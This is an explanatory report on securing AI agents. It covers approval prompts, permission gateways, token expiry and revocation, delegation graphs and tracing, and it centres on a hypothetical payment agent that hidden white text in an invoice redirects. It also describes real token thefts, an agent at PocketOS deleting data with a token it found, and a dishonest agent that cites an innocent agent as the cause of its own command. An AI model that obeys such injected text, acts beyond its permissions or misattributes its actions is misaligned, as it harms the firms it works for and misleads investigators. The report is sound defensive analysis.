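Most of these methods eventually rely on a person to approve access. Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail requests and found that MiniScope needed confirmation for between 18% and 60% of them, depending on the user's habits. A simulated user who always chose "Always allow" soon stopped getting confirmation requests, but by then the agent had permanent access to everything it had requested.

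Approval fatigue is the tendency to approve requests without reading them after seeing too many. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of permission prompts. In a test, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

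Anthropic used this study to support making the classifier the default in its own product. The testers also weren't working on their own code, so they may have been less careful than usual, but that wouldn't easily explain why they got worse as the session went on. Claude Code users are much more attentive when the agent presents a whole plan, and reject 39% of plans and 3% of individual requests. This suggests the clerk should review one list of 12 payees and amounts instead of approving each tool call.

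The wording of a prompt matters too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. Such prompts show a command but not its effect on the user's files, such as what a script will delete.

Reducing the number of approval prompts helps only if the important ones remain. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tested approval systems with simulated approvers. Agents completed all 97 legitimate AgentDojo tasks with an average of 0.75 prompts per task. But when an attacker flooded one type of approver with requests, the attack always succeeded. Limiting the number of requests cut its success rate to 45–60% in most designs, which is still far too high for payments.

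### Services that offer only broad permissions

If the payment service offers only one key with full access, the company can put a gateway in front of the service. The gateway holds the key, checks each request against the company's own narrower rules and forwards only the requests that pass. MiniScope works this way, and Muruaga proposes the same arrangement.

A gateway protects the company only if the agent has no other route to the service. Railway already had safer interfaces for agents, but PocketOS's agent went directly to the API with the token it had found. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists products that restrict an agent's folders, network connections or whole computing environment. The coding agent Codex, for example, starts with network access turned off. Restricting file or network access might have kept PocketOS's agent from reading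 the token or reaching Railway.

### Harm within the permissions

An agent can do damage without exceeding its permissions. Several participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that did more than asked while staying inside the permitted workspace. An agent that pays invoices could have exactly the right permissions and still pay one three weeks early, or one that the company had begun to dispute that morning.

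InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 prompt injection cases, includes 510 in which a tool call does harm directly, without stealing data. Muruaga found that 60.4% of these attacks still succeeded with all of the restrictions in place, because each used a single kind of action that the agent had permission to perform.

Checking the values in each call, as Progent's rules do, would stop much of the misuse within scope. But finer limits take more work to write and can lead to more approval requests. Zhu and colleagues could have restricted a Slack message to one recipient, but they chose broader permissions because they feared that users would approve detailed requests without reading them. For an agent that makes 12 payments a week, the finer limits seem worth the trouble. For one that sends hundreds of messages a day, the company may have to accept some misuse within scope and rely on detecting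 and reversing it.

### Permitted actions that do harm together

Two permissions can be harmless separately and dangerous together. An agent that can read confidential documents and send external email can leak the documents, even if each action has a legitimate use. Muruaga's system keeps a history of the kinds of action in a session and a list *X* of forbidden pairs. It refuses a new action *a* if

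{type(*h*), type(*a*)} is in *X* for some earlier action *h*.

In the payment run, the company could forbid an agent from both changing bank details and making a payment in the same session. The system can also forbid longer sequences, such as reading a document, saving a copy and then sending the copy.

Muruaga proves that no permitted sequence can produce a forbidden outcome if the list covers at least one necessary pair for every such outcome and the system checks actions one at a time. The first condition is hard to meet. None of InjecAgent's 544 data theft attacks succeeded with the full list, but 39.9% did after Muruaga removed one pair.

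Muruaga also simulated a completely compromised model by inserting the attacker's tool call after the agent's first legitimate one, in 609 combinations of tasks and attacks from AgentDojo. Attempts to send data or money out succeeded in 75–100% of cases without the system, depending on the setting, and in none with it. A separate check of each action against the declared task cut the success rate of destructive actions from 38.6% to 4.0%, and that of unwanted changes, such as edits to scheduled payments, from 90.5% to 12.1%.

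Across 949 combinations, the protection lowered task completion by 13.9 percentage points when the system refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve those actions. In banking, completion fell from 68.8% to 50.0% without approvals and to 58.8% with them. When Muruaga ran Progent with handwritten rules on the same benchmark, it also stopped every attack and completed a similar share of tasks, so forbidden pairs aren't the only way to get this result.

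Dangerous pairs of permissions can also be spread across several agents. If the paying agent can't edit the ledger but a supplier records agent can, an attacker who influences both can still take the two steps needed to redirect a payment. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes looking for such combinations when a company designs its system.

Muruaga's history covers only one session, and an attack split between two sessions got through. In the payment run, the white text could contain only an instruction to change the supplier's bank details. A week later, a new instance with a clean history could look up the supplier in the ledger and pay the attacker.

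## How short lifetimes limit damage

A credential's permissions determine what a thief can do with it, and its lifetime determines for how long. The credential stops working when it expires, even if nobody has noticed the theft.

### The exposure window

Suppose a token has a lifetime *L* and a thief copies it at a random moment during that lifetime. The token's remaining life is equally likely to be anything from 0 to *L*, so the thief can use it for *L*/2 on average.

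Now suppose the company detects the theft and revokes the token after a time *T*, which is no longer than *L*. With probability *T*/*L*, the token had less than *T* left and expires first, giving the thief *T*/2 on average. Otherwise the thief has the whole of *T*. The mean usable time is therefore

(*T*/*L*) × *T*/2 + (1 − *T*/*L*) × *T* = *T* − *T*²/(2*L*)

If detection takes 10 days, a thief can use a stolen 90-day token for an average of 10 − 100/180, or about 9.4 days. A 15-minute token expires long before detection, so the thief can use it for 7.5 minutes on average, about 1,800 times less.

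| Token lifetime | Time until revocation | Mean usable time |
|---|---|---|
| No expiry | 10 days | 10 days |
| 90 days | 10 days | 9.4 days |
| 90 days | 1 hour | Almost 1 hour |
| 1 hour | 10 days | 30 minutes |
| 15 minutes | 10 days | 7.5 minutes |
| 15 minutes | 5 minutes | 4.2 minutes |

A 90-day limit on token lifetime shortens an attacker's access by only about half a day compared with no limit, so a company that uses 90-day tokens depends almost entirely on detection. With 15-minute tokens, fast detection shortens that access by a few minutes at most.

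The formula assumes that the thief steals one token at a random point in its lifetime, starts using it at once and can't get another. It also assumes that detection time doesn't depend on the token's age and that revocation takes effect everywhere immediately. A thief who can wait for a fresh token gets all of *L* instead of half.

### The Drift thefts

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites. Many connected it to Salesforce, where they keep customer records. Drift's owner, Salesloft, reports on its security page, the *Trust Center*, that an attacker got into its GitHub account between March and June 2025. The attacker then reached Drift's systems on Amazon's cloud and took the OAuth tokens that Drift held for its customers.

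*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attacker used these tokens from 8 August until at least 18 August to export customers' Salesforce records, and searched the records for passwords and cloud keys. The attacker also used other stolen tokens to open email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

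Kolhe (2026), who works for the identity software company Okta, writes in *AI Security* that many of the tokens were months old and had never expired. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active tokens on 20 August, 12 days after the first known misuse. If the tokens had lasted 90 days, the thief would still have had access for an average of 11.2 of those 12 days, according to the formula, so that limit would hardly have helped.

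According to a timeline from Cloudflare (2025), one of the affected companies, the attacker first logged in to its Salesforce account on 12 August and spent several days studying the records. On 17 August, the attacker exported the text of Cloudflare's customer support cases in 3 minutes and 22 seconds. In a notice on 20 August, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect Drift but didn't mention that anyone had stolen tokens (Krebs on Security, 2025). Cloudflare learned on 23 August that the theft had affected it.

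The stolen text contained 104 Cloudflare API tokens. Revoking Drift's tokens did not disable the Cloudflare tokens, so Cloudflare had to find and replace them separately. It found no suspicious activity involving them. It also began replacing secrets weekly for services connected to Salesforce. By the formula, a thief would then be able to use a stolen secret for 3.5 days on average if nobody noticed the theft.

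### Context.ai and Vercel

In June 2025, Context.ai launched an office product whose AI agents could act in users' other applications. An employee of Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions, according to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026). The resulting OAuth token gave access to the employee's Google Workspace account.

Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) traces the theft to password-stealing malware that infected a Context.ai employee's computer in about February 2026. In March, the attacker entered Context.ai's systems on Amazon's cloud and took users' tokens. Context.ai discovered the intrusion that month, hired investigators and shut those systems down, but the shutdown did not cancel the copied tokens. Context.ai did not realise until April, after hearing from Vercel, that the attacker had probably taken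 tokens.

The product had launched the previous June, so the employee's grant was at most about ten months old when the attacker took the token. Changing the employee's password would not have ended the grant, because an OAuth token works without the password.

The attacker used the token to take over the employee's Google Workspace account and then the employee's Vercel account (Vercel, 2026). From there, the attacker reached Vercel's internal systems and decrypted some customers' environment variables, where developers often store database passwords and API keys. The attacker could read only the variables that customers had not marked as sensitive.

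One customer reported that OpenAI had warned of a leaked API key on 10 April, nine days before Vercel announced the incident. The customer said the key had existed only on Vercel. Trend Micro treats this as a single unconfirmed report, but it suggests that some stolen secrets were circulating before their owners knew to replace them.

Vercel warns customers that deleting their projects or accounts won't make them safe, because the stolen secrets may still give access to other companies' systems. The lifetime of the first token therefore limits only part of the damage. If that token gives access to a store of permanent passwords, each password has its own exposure window, which starts when the thief reads it.

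### How long leaked secrets keep working

Many secrets stay valid for years after they become public. GitGuardian's *State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) retested secrets that had leaked in 2022. Nearly 70% of them still worked in January 2025, and over 64% a year later. GitGuardian reports that 77% of the secrets found in 2025 still worked. Owners who don't cancel a secret in the first year apparently seldom do so later. One reason is that nobody is sure which production systems will stop working if the secret is cancelled.

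In August 2026, Truffle Security (2026) rechecked 10,616 pairs of publicly leaked Amazon cloud keys. eSecurity Planet's *Thousands of Leaked AWS Access Keys Are Still Active* (2026) reports that 9,308 of them, or 88%, still worked, and that 768 gave full administrative control of corporate accounts. The median working key was five years old, and nobody had ever replaced it. The study doesn't show that attackers used the keys. Truffle Security sells tools for finding leaked secrets.

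Experiments with deliberately leaked keys show how quickly strangers try them. Help Net Security's *The shocking speed of AWS key exploitation* (2024) describes an experiment from that year in which attackers used AWS keys within minutes when researchers posted them on GitHub or Docker Hub. Attackers took several hours to use keys posted on Pastebin, and one to five days for those on Reddit and Stack Overflow. In Entro Security's *LLMjacking in the Wild*, the first attempt came after 17 minutes on average. An article on longform.social gives 30 to 105 seconds for six cases in May 2026, but it deserves less weight because it has no named author.

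If a token with lifetime *L* leaks at a random moment in its life and a thief finds it after a time *d*, the chance that it still works is 1 − *d*/*L*, or zero if *d* is longer than *L*. A 15-minute token still works two-thirds of the time after a five-minute delay, but never after Entro's average delay of 17 minutes. A 90-day token almost always works after either delay. Short lifetimes are therefore very effective at protecting tokens left in old logs and code, but much less effective against a thief who is watching for new leaks.

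Companies can also try to prevent leaks, while expiry limits the damage from any that still occur. On 15 September 2026, NIST (2026) published final guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse (IR 8587), which aim to help organisations avoid exposing tokens to attackers.

### Why expiry can disappoint

An access token that expires after 15 minutes often comes with a refresh token, a longer-lasting credential that the agent's software exchanges for new access tokens. Without one, the clerk would have to sign in again every 15 minutes. A thief who takes a usable refresh token can keep getting new access tokens, so the *L* in the formula should be the refresh token's lifetime. In the Drift case, Salesloft had to revoke both kinds of token.

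The authorisation server can make a refresh token harder to abuse by requiring the program's own secret along with it, or by tying it to a private key, as DPoP does. The server can also replace the refresh token at every use and cancel the whole series if an old one reappears. If a thief and the real agent both hold a copy, whichever uses it second triggers the cancellation, although the thief may already have had one working access token.

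These protections fail against a thief who remains on the machine that renews the credentials. The thief can copy each new credential or use it there, and the exposure lasts until someone removes the thief. Salesloft dates the intrusion from 22 March to 5 September 2025. Tokens that lasted 15 minutes would have given little protection while the attacker could still reach the place that stored their replacements.

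A short-lived token may also last long enough for an attacker to do damage. A 15-minute token stolen at a random moment has a 78% chance of lasting the 3 minutes and 22 seconds that the Cloudflare export took, although the attacker there had already spent days preparing. For a deletion that takes nine seconds, as at PocketOS, the chance is 99%. Hackread's *Exposed AWS Credentials Lead to AI-Assisted Cloud Breach in 8 Minutes* describes an intruder who took eight minutes to go from exposed test credentials to full control of a company's cloud account in November 2025. An intruder with that control can usually create new credentials, which don't expire when the original ones do.

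In the payment run, the paying agent misuses its own valid token within seconds of receiving it, without anyone having to steal it. Expiry would help only if the harmful step came later, for example if the agent tried to send the money in the evening with a token that expired at lunchtime.

An agent may also prepare an operation that takes effect after the approval behind it has lapsed, as Zhou and Zhang note. If the paying agent schedules a transfer for Friday and its token expires on Thursday, the expiry doesn't stop the payment. The payment service would have to check again on Friday that the authorisation was still valid, or the company would have to cancel the transfer.

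### Cancelling a credential early

Revocation ends a credential before it expires. Many services check signed tokens without contacting the issuer, so they will accept a revoked token until it expires unless they receive revocation information some other way.

| Method | When a stolen token stops working | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry alone | At the time written in the token | Nobody can end it sooner |
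| Asking the issuer on every request | At the first request after revocation | Adds delay, and the issuer must always be reachable |
| Downloading a list of cancelled credentials | When the service next fetches the list | The list can be hours old |
| Event signals from the issuer | When the message arrives | Both organisations must support the messages, and one can get lost |

A service that can't reach the issuer has to either refuse every request or accept tokens that the issuer may have cancelled. Storing each of the issuer's responses for a few minutes reduces the load on the issuer but delays revocation by the same amount. Event signals avoid the need for constant checks. Under OpenID's Continuous Access Evaluation Profile, for example, an identity provider can notify other services that a session has ended or that a user's credentials have changed.

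All of these methods except expiry require somebody to know about the theft. Context.ai found the break-in and hired investigators but still missed the stolen tokens. The company must also be able to invalidate every credential. Salesloft could invalidate Drift's OAuth tokens centrally, but customers who had connected Drift with an API key had to revoke each key themselves at the service that issued it. It seems sensible to give credentials short lifetimes, which limit the damage from unnoticed thefts, and to revoke them when a theft is discovered.

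### Withdrawing one delegation

Revocation is harder when agents have passed authority to one another. Suppose the paying agent and an audit agent have each authorised the reading agent to open invoices, and the reading agent has authorised a translation agent at an outside firm. If the company withdraws the paying agent's delegation to the reading agent, which agents should stop?

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, treat the agents as points in a graph and each delegation as an edge, an arrow from the agent that gives authority to the one that receives it. An agent has authority if at least one unbroken path of valid delegations leads to it from a trusted starting point, such as the company's authorisation server. If reach(*G*) is the set of agents with such a path in the graph *G*, withdrawing the edge *e* should stop exactly

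reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* without *e*)

that is, the agents that had a path before and have none afterwards. In the example nobody should stop, because the audit agent's delegation still supports the reading agent and, through it, the translation agent.

A simpler system might cancel everything below the withdrawn edge, which would interrupt the audit. Another might cancel only agents inside the company. If the audit agent had never been involved, that would be a security failure, because the outside translation agent would keep working after its authority had been withdrawn.

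When the company withdraws several delegations at once, the software has to remove all of those edges before it looks for paths. If the company withdraws both the paying agent's and the audit agent's delegations, software that checks them separately finds another path both times and stops nobody. Liu and colleagues tested checking withdrawals separately on 39,991 sets of withdrawals in random graphs, and this method missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases.

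The tests also covered 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, a toolkit for building agents, with 20 runs of each. In 13 of the 25, at least one agent received authority from more than one other. In all 320 withdrawals where a shared agent still had another path, VERA kept the agent working, while the method that cancels everything below the edge stopped it. This result follows from the definitions, so it is better evidence that the software works than that one policy is best. The workflows were controlled tests, so they can't show how often companies would have this problem.

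VERA adds signatures so that an outside firm can check the result without contacting a central server. For graphs of 200 to 2,000 agents, checking the proof took between 46 and 464 milliseconds. A service does this once per revocation, so this doesn't delay individual tool calls.

VERA does not deliver the news of a revocation, and Liu and colleagues suggest budgeting for the delay. An agent that makes *v* requests a second can still make about

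*v* × (lifetime + delivery delay)

requests on withdrawn authority. At two requests a second, with a 15-minute lifetime and a five-second delay, that is 1,810 requests. The rule about paths also suits only delegations that are true alternatives. If a payment needs two approvals, losing one should stop it. And if someone has stolen the reading agent's key, the company should cancel all of that agent's authority, whichever path it came by.

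### Keeping lasting secrets away from the agent

When a service offers only a permanent key, a gateway can act as a broker and use the key for the agent, so that a hijacked agent has nothing lasting to leak. Yu, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *SUDP*, go further and require the user's approval for a specific operation. In the payment run, their protocol would work like this:

1. The paying agent proposes an operation, such as paying £3,200 to supplier 12's account, with an expiry time and a maximum number of uses.
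2. The broker, which they call a custodian, adds a random value that works once and lasts for minutes.
3. The clerk's own device displays the operation. If the clerk approves, the device signs a hash that covers the operation and the random value. It sends the signature to the custodian with a key that unlocks the stored secret.
4. The custodian checks the signature, unlocks the secret, makes the payment and returns only the result to the agent.

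If a hidden instruction changes the account number after the clerk has approved the payment, the hash changes and the custodian refuses the payment. If the instruction changes the number before approval, the device displays the attacker's account and the clerk has to notice that it is wrong. One signature can cover a list of operations, so the clerk could review all 12 payments together.

Yu and colleagues compare SUDP with other designs using their own criteria. By their ratings, two existing brokers, Aegis and IronClaw, keep secrets from a compromised agent but don't tie each use to an operation that the user approved. Several delegation protocols do more to record the user's authority, but they leave a reusable credential with the agent. SUDP meets six of the seven security properties they define. It needs special hardware to meet the seventh, which is protecting the secret while it is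 in the custodian's memory. The protocol adds less than a millisecond to each call, not counting the time a person takes to read the request.

A broker also gathers many secrets in one place. SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) points out that Salesloft's side of the connection held the customers' tokens, so a break-in there exposed the customers' data. Drift was in effect a badly protected broker for hundreds of companies. SUDP addresses this risk by encrypting the stored secrets so that nobody can read them without a key from the user's device. That works well for a clerk who approves payments once a week, but a chatbot that runs all night would need a standing approval from the user, which SUDP allows for low-risk tasks. The custodian would then presumably have to keep the unlocking key available, and an attacker who broke into the custodian could use that key too.

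### What short lifetimes cost

Frequent renewal makes the issuer a single point of failure for every agent. An agent that renews its token halfway through the token's lifetime can always survive an outage of half that lifetime, which is 45 days for a 90-day token and seven and a half minutes for a 15-minute one. Shortening the lifetime also increases the issuer's load proportionally. Ten thousand agent instances would send it one renewal about every six and a half minutes with 90-day tokens, and about 22 a second with 15-minute tokens.

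Clock errors also matter more when tokens are short-lived. A service whose clock is five minutes fast rejects a 15-minute token after only ten minutes. To avoid this, services often accept tokens briefly after they expire. A five-minute allowance raises the average time a thief can use a stolen 15-minute token from 7.5 to 12.5 minutes, but makes no practical difference for a 90-day token.

Some tasks outlast any sensible token lifetime. If the paying agent has to wait overnight for a manager to settle a disputed invoice, its token will expire before it can continue. The token might also expire after seven of the 12 payments, in which case the agent must resume without paying anyone twice. Automatic renewal solves both problems but can extend access long after anyone needs it. Kolhe imagines an auditor asking about an agent that read customer data on day 45, although its task had ended on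 day 10 and the employee had left on day 30. The only available answer is that the token was valid for 90 days. A chain of 15-minute tokens would be no better if the issuer renewed each one without checking whether the task was still open.

For the payment run, the company could let the issuer renew 15-minute tokens until the clerk closes the task or the working day ends. Any later renewal would require the clerk's approval. An afternoon's work would use a dozen or more tokens, each with its own identifier in the logs, so an investigator would need some other reference to link them to one task.

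## How agent actions are recorded with causal links

Distributed tracing links the tokens and log entries that belong to one task. The software that starts a task gives it a random identifier, and every system that works on the task includes that identifier in its records. Each record also identifies the calling step. Without these references, an investigator has to match separate logs by time.

### Why matching by time fails

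The wrong payment leaves entries in four logs. The model provider's log shows that the company's account called a model, and when. The agent program's log lists the tools it ran. The payment service's log has the amount, the destination account and a token. The cloud company that hosts the invoice store logs each file opened. By default, these logs share no identifier.

Suppose forty copies of the paying agent are running and together open two invoices a second. If up to 20 seconds can pass between opening an invoice and paying it, about 40 invoices could have prompted any one payment. In general, with *r* entries a second and a window of *w* seconds, there are about *r* × *w* candidates. Clock errors widen the window the investigator has to search. For example, if the payment firm's clock is 30 seconds slow, the payment appears to come before the invoice that caused it.

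A time window can also be too narrow. In *Agentic Cloud Decoys*, Manivannan and Alharthi (2026) test a tool that groups Amazon cloud log entries into one incident if they share a user, key, network address and storage bucket and come no more than 15 minutes apart. The tool fully reconstructed nine of ten simulated attacks. In the other, the attacker waited 20 minutes between listing the files and opening one, so the tool reported two incidents.

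### Traces and spans

Most current tracing tools follow the design of Dapper, which Google built to show its developers how systems spread over many machines were behaving. A single web search could involve thousands of machines. *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) reports that even Google's most experienced engineers routinely guessed wrong about why such a system was slow.

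Some earlier tools inferred the connections between log entries statistically. This requires no changes to the programs, but it needs a lot of data, and a tendency across thousands of payments can't identify the invoice behind one of them. Dapper instead tags every record, as did a few systems before it:

1. The first system to handle a request creates a trace identifier and a root span. A span is the record of one timed step.
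2. For each further step, the software creates a span with its own identifier, a name, and start and end times. The span also includes the identifier of its parent, the span that called it.
3. When one system calls another, it sends the trace identifier and its current span identifier with the request.
4. The receiving system keeps the trace identifier and records the caller's span as the parent of its own.
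5. Each system sends its finished spans to a central store, which assembles them into a tree.

The shape of the tree doesn't depend on accurate clocks, because each span records its parent's ID. Dapper can also use the tree to correct for clock errors. A server can't receive a request before the caller sends it, so the caller's timestamps set limits on the server's.

W3C's *Trace Context* (2021) standardises the web header that carries these identifiers between tools from different companies. In the payment run, the header could be:

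`traceparent: 00-5d41a7c09be2436f8a10c3d97e62b4f1-3fa09c5be7d21846-01`

The first two characters are the format version. The next 32 are the trace identifier, and the 16 after those identify the caller's span. The final "01" means the caller may have recorded this step.

A span has only one parent, but a step can depend on several earlier steps or on work done in another task. Tracing tools can record these dependencies as span links, which are references to other spans, including spans in other traces. For example, the white text might lead an agent to change the bank details in one task, and a later task might pay the new account. The two tasks would have separate trees, but if the ledger stored the trace and span identifiers with each change of bank details, the payment's span could link to the span for the change.

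### Standard names for agents' steps

Traces are easier to search when different programs use the same names for the same steps. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that many monitoring products support, publishes such names. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines `invoke_agent` for calling an agent and `execute_tool` for running a tool. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers calls to the model, and the names of these spans usually start with `chat`.

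The conventions were still unfinished in late 2026. According to Greptime (2026), version 1.37 reorganised how spans store chat history, version 1.39 added the Model Context Protocol, and version 1.41 required each tool span's name to include the tool's name. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the project moved the conventions to a separate repository in June. On 21 August they still had "Development" status, and the new repository had no official release.

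Software that claims to follow the conventions often doesn't. *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild* (Groves, 2026), a talk by an engineer at the monitoring company Datadog, compares more than a dozen tools. Some replace the standard field names with their own, and one sends every number as text. A wrong name causes no error message, so a dashboard may show zero. OpenLIT, one of the better tools, attaches tool calls to the parent span instead of giving each its own, so the change to the supplier's bank details would have no span of its own. Groves rates several newer frameworks highly, including Pydantic AI and Microsoft's Agent Framework, but advises developers to inspect the raw output.

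Adding tracing to each new agent framework still takes a lot of engineering time, according to OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026). OpenTelemetry has been testing whether a team of AI agents can do much of that work. A program called Weaver checks the telemetry against the GenAI semantic conventions, and engineers review the code.

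### The payment run as a trace

Suppose again that the company has given the paying agent full access to the ledger. The main spans might look like this, with several model calls left out:

| Span | Parent | Start | Recorded by | Name | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 14:02:10 | Clerk's application | `invoke_agent paying-agent` | The clerk asks the agent to pay the week's approved invoices |
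| 2 | 1 | 14:31:40 | Paying agent | `invoke_agent reading-agent` | The paying agent hands over invoice 2071 |
| 3 | 2 | 14:31:41 | Reading agent | `execute_tool open_invoice` | The text of the PDF, including the white text, enters the reading agent's context |
| 4 | 2 | 14:31:43 | Reading agent | `chat` | The model reports the amount due and new bank details |
| 5 | 1 | 14:31:50 | Paying agent | `chat` | The model reads the report and asks to change the ledger |
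| 6 | 1 | 14:31:54 | Paying agent | `execute_tool update_bank_details` | Supplier 12's account changes from one ending 4410 to one ending 9036 |
| 7 | 1 | 14:32:01 | Paying agent | `execute_tool create_payment` | The agent's software requests a payment of £3,200 |
| 8 | 7 | 14:32:01 | Payment service | `POST /payments` | The money goes to the account ending 9036 |

The table follows the monitoring company Honeycomb's rule that the calling program records the `invoke_agent` span and the called agent records its own steps under its own name.

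An investigator who starts from span 8 can retrieve the other seven by their shared trace identifier, without sorting through 40 candidate invoices. But span 6, which records the change of bank details, has as its parent span 1, which records the clerk's request, and the invoice is on a different branch. Someone who read the tree literally might conclude that the clerk had asked for the change.

### Earlier than, called by and influenced by

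When an investigator says that one event led to another, they could mean any of these relations:

| Relation | Meaning | Example | Does an ordinary trace record it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier than | A happened before B | Somebody opened invoice 2071 before the payment, along with many other invoices | Yes, as accurately as the clocks allow |
| Called by | A's software requested B | The payment tool in span 7 called the payment service in span 8 | Yes, if every system passes on the header |
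| Influenced by | B would have been different without A | The white text led to the change in the ledger | No |

A language model's choice depends on all the text in its context, so knowing which program called which is not enough for an agent, though it often is for ordinary software. In span 5, that context includes the developer's instructions, the tool descriptions, the clerk's request and the reading agent's report.

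The agent's software could record these sources by giving each piece of text an identifier when it enters the context and listing the identifiers in the span for every model call. The list for span 5 would include the report from span 4, and the list for span 4 would include the PDF from span 3. An investigator could then trace from the ledger back to the invoice.

Such a list shows what could have influenced the model, but finding out what did would require running the step again without the suspicious text. The lists also become less useful as the context grows. By the twelfth invoice, the paying agent's context may contain 12 reports, and the span for each later model call would list them all. Starting a new agent instance for each invoice would keep the lists short.

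Agents can also state the links themselves. In *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026), each agent signs its messages and cites the earlier messages it is acting on. A citation can be much more specific than a list of everything in the context, but it can also be false. Du and Chen show that a dishonest agent can issue a harmful command and cite an innocent agent's message as the reason. Similarly, a model that had followed the white text might cite the clerk's request. Influence that bypasses the recorded messages, for example through a shared file, leaves no citation. It seems safer to have the software list every source and to treat an agent's citations as clues.

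### What ordinary spans lack

*Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical coding agent that reads a bug report with hidden instructions, leaks a developer's credentials and deletes the project's history. The logs show only a series of tool calls that look legitimate. An ordinary trace would put those calls in order, but they would still look legitimate.

The agent conventions have fields for an agent's ID, name and version, which come from the application and prove nothing by themselves. The required and recommended fields that OpenTelemetry lists for creating or calling an agent don't include the principal, the token or the policy decision. A company can add its own fields for these. For span 6, they could be:

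| Added field | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | `spiffe://company.example/accounts/paying-agent`, instance 17 | The agent's certificate and the platform that started the instance |
| Principal | The clerk | The token, after the ledger has checked its signature |
| Token identifier | T-214 | The token |
| Policy decision | Allowed, under version 8 of the rule "full ledger access" | The ledger or a gateway |
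| Text sources | The clerk's request and the report from span 4 | The software that assembles the model's context |

The span should contain the token's identifier and never the token itself, because anyone who can read the log could use a logged bearer token until it expires. The company should also record refusals. If the ledger had refused the change, the record of that refusal might have been the first sign of the attack.

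*CUSTOS* (Srinivasan and Paramadilok, 2026) tested how much of a similar record existing logs could fill. The record covers the identity, action, resource, risk, decision and timestamp precision. Across five public datasets, logs from identity systems filled 64–75% of the fields and network logs filled 18–30%. These percentages count only whether a source has the fields, not whether anyone could match its records with those from another system.

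### Matching tokens to lasting identities

Short-lived tokens make this matching harder. The payment service's log may contain only a token identifier, and by the time the real supplier complains, that token expired weeks ago. The authorisation server therefore has to keep a record of every token it issued:

| Token | Valid on 4 December | Agent instance | Principal | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
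| T-201 | 14:02–14:17 | Paying agent, 17 | Clerk | 5d41… |
| T-214 | 14:17–14:32 | Paying agent, 17 | Clerk | 5d41… |
| T-229 | 14:32–14:47 | Paying agent, 17 | Clerk | 5d41… |

The paying agent changed the bank details in the ledger with T-214 and made the payment seven seconds later with T-229. An investigator who searched the logs only for T-229 would miss the change to the bank details. With this table, they can look up T-229, find instance 17 and the clerk, and then search for the other tokens that the instance used. When an agent exchanges one token for another, the server should also record the original token.

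Amazon's cloud log, CloudTrail, has the same problem. Manivannan and Alharthi explain that a user who takes on a role receives a temporary key, and that CloudTrail attributes the user's actions to the temporary session. Grouping the entries by session splits one attacker's activity across sessions, while grouping them by network address can combine the activity of unrelated people. The investigator needs a separate lookup to find the long-term account behind each session.

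Rahman (2026), in *CSTS*, points out that common log formats, including OpenTelemetry's, standardise individual events but don't define an identity that persists across sessions and vendors. Each company has to write its own rules for matching events. The table above is easy to keep when one authorisation server issues all the tokens, but the payment firm has its own server and its own table. The two firms would have to agree on an identifier that both record.

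### Where to record

Software **inside the agent program** can record the most about why an action happened. It assembles the model's context, so it can list the sources of each piece of text. But its record may be incomplete. If the agent writes a script and runs it, the trace may contain one span for starting the script and nothing about what the script did. An attacker who takes over the program can also make it record false spans.

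A gateway between the agent and other services can record each request, its token and the policy decision. Wang, whose employer sells a gateway, notes that a gateway does not record local planning, local tools or calls that bypass it. The PocketOS deletion would have bypassed a gateway built for the agent's approved tools.

**The operating system** can record which programs started, which files they opened and which machines they contacted, whatever the agent's own software reports. It would have recorded PocketOS's agent opening the file that contained the token. These records show less about what an action was for. For an encrypted connection, a network log shows the time, destination and amount of data, but not that the request was for a payment. The agent's software can include its process number in each span, which makes the spans easier to match to the operating system's records.

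The payment run probably needs at least the first two. The operating system's records matter more for agents that can run commands.

Some evidence exists only in a running program's memory, and an automatic response to an attack can destroy it by killing the program. Srinivasan and Paramadilok tested this by planting evidence in a container, a packaged program running in isolation. Their software lost the evidence in all 1,000 trials when it started copying the memory and killed the program at the same moment, but saved it in all 1,000 when it waited for the copy to finish. Waiting delayed the shutdown by 0.14 seconds, and the copy used about 10 megabytes of storage per event. This doesn't help if the attacker destroys the evidence first.

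### Broken traces

If a system drops the trace header, the next system creates a new trace identifier, and the tree splits in two. Google avoided most such breaks because nearly all its programs used the same communication libraries. But Sigelman and colleagues found that 73 of Google's thousands of applications needed manual changes to pass on the identifiers, and that Dapper sometimes connected unrelated events. A company whose agents, tools and services come from different suppliers can expect more of these problems. Groves writes that one layer that doesn't follow the standard breaks the whole chain. The conventions for the Model Context Protocol include passing the W3C header to tools, but each product has to implement them.

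Some breaks are deliberate. W3C warns that outsiders can forge trace identifiers to make monitoring data useless, or make a service record so much that it slows down or runs up a large bill. The payment firm may therefore start a new trace for every request from outside. Span 8 would then be in a separate trace, but the company could still find it if the payment service returned a payment number and the agent's software saved it in span 7. A trace identifier also does not prove who sent a request, because anyone who has seen one can copy it.

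### Sampling and storage

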